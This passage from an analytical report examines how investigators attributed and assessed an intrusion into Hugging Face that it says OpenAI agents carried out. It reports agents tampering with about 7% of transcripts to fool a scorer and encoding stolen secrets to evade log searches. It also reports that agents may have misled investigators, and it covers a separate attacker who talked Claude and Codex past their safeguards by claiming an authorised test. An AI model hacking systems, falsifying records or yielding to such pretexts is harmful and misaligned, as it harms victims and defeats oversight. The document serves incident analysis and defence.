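Some of the best evidence in this case came from logs that the agents could access. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had altered parts of at least 96 of them, or about 7%, to show a different action or result from the real one. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, not human investigators, and all the alterations METR found were small, obvious tests. But METR acknowledges that it could have missed subtler ones.

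The 7% applies to OpenAI's transcripts, not to the logs that Hugging Face recovered from Modal. But the agents controlled the machine those logs came from, so the logs deserve at least as much suspicion. An operator should count a tier as passed only when its own systems, such as its canary tokens, confirm it.

Even when nobody has tampered with the records, a hurried reading can also make an attack look more or less advanced than it was. According to SANS's *SEC536*, Hugging Face's responders had to sort through agents' monologues and test code that looked like rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. An analyst who mistook that code for real rootkits would have credited the attacker with a tool it wasn't using. Relying on a simple search of the logs could have led an analyst to underestimate the attack, because noze reports that such a search recovered only a quarter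 of the stolen secrets. The agents had encoded the rest.

Even METR's findings are an imperfect standard for checking the method. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do much of the analysis, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits. The agents made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time. They were also copies of a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that they had misled the investigators.

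More evidence turned up in September. In Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, Forman, Kharlov and colleagues describe a trail of public web links in which the agents had stored pieces of code. The researchers reassembled more than 80,000 scripts and fragments. Hugging Face confirmed that these matched material it already had, but it hadn't known about this set of links, which had been public for over two months. One chain of links also contained a clue to the source, a mention of OpenAI's internal software service.

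This is encouraging for outside analysis, because Forman and colleagues needed no access to either company. But the scripts show only what the agents tried to do, not how often it worked, so they can't supply the successes and failures that an item response model needs.

The investigation began when the founders of a startup called Parse learned on 11 September that OpenAI agents had tried to use their product in June. The September findings concern activity in June and July, so they add detail to the same case rather than provide a second escape on which to test the method.

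### An attacker's working folder

In another 2026 case, investigators could identify the AI agents directly from the attacker's files. Security researchers at OpenAnalysis (OALABS) recovered a working directory showing that the attacker had used Claude and OpenAI's Codex. According to VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation*, the attacker repeatedly told the agents that they were taking part in an authorised security test. The agents then helped with several stages of the intrusion.

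In this case the attacker had talked hosted models past their safeguards. That was one of Hugging Face's two guesses about its own intrusion, where it was reasonable but wrong. The directory also showed that a person gave the instructions but relied heavily on the agents for planning and technical execution. A decoy would have recorded only the resulting commands, and any score would have measured the person and the agents together. Without the person, the agents might have done much worse, or might never have attacked anyone.

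### An assessment for 16 July

Hugging Face could have published a rough ability estimate with its first announcement. If its engineers had judged that the attacker's route would take a skilled person eight hours, the slope and flat prior from the worked estimate would have given an 87% chance, after this one success, that the attacker had at least even odds of succeeding at eight-hour tasks. If the route really takes two hours, that chance falls to 76%. The prior alone gives 55%, so the success accounts for only part of either figure.

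A victim's estimate from a real attack is also subject to selection bias. Attackers may try many companies and get into the weakest, and each victim sees only what happened on its own systems. This is a reason for low confidence in the estimate of the attacker's ability, even though the evidence that the break-in succeeded is very strong.

The following assessment uses only what Hugging Face knew at the time, together with that eight-hour judgement. The percentages are illustrative:

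> AI agents almost certainly issued most of the commands (at least 95%, high confidence). Hugging Face has no evidence that a person directed individual steps, but a person may have chosen the target (30%, low confidence). The model is unknown. It may be a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, but there is at least a 20% chance of some other explanation (low confidence). One agent using many sandboxes and several agents working together are about equally likely (low confidence). The attacker as a whole, with its present tools and computing budget, probably has at least a 50% chance of breaching defences that would take a skilled person eight hours to breach (about 80%, low confidence, because nobody has timed the route). The evidence isn't enough to set an upper limit or to estimate what a single agent could do alone.
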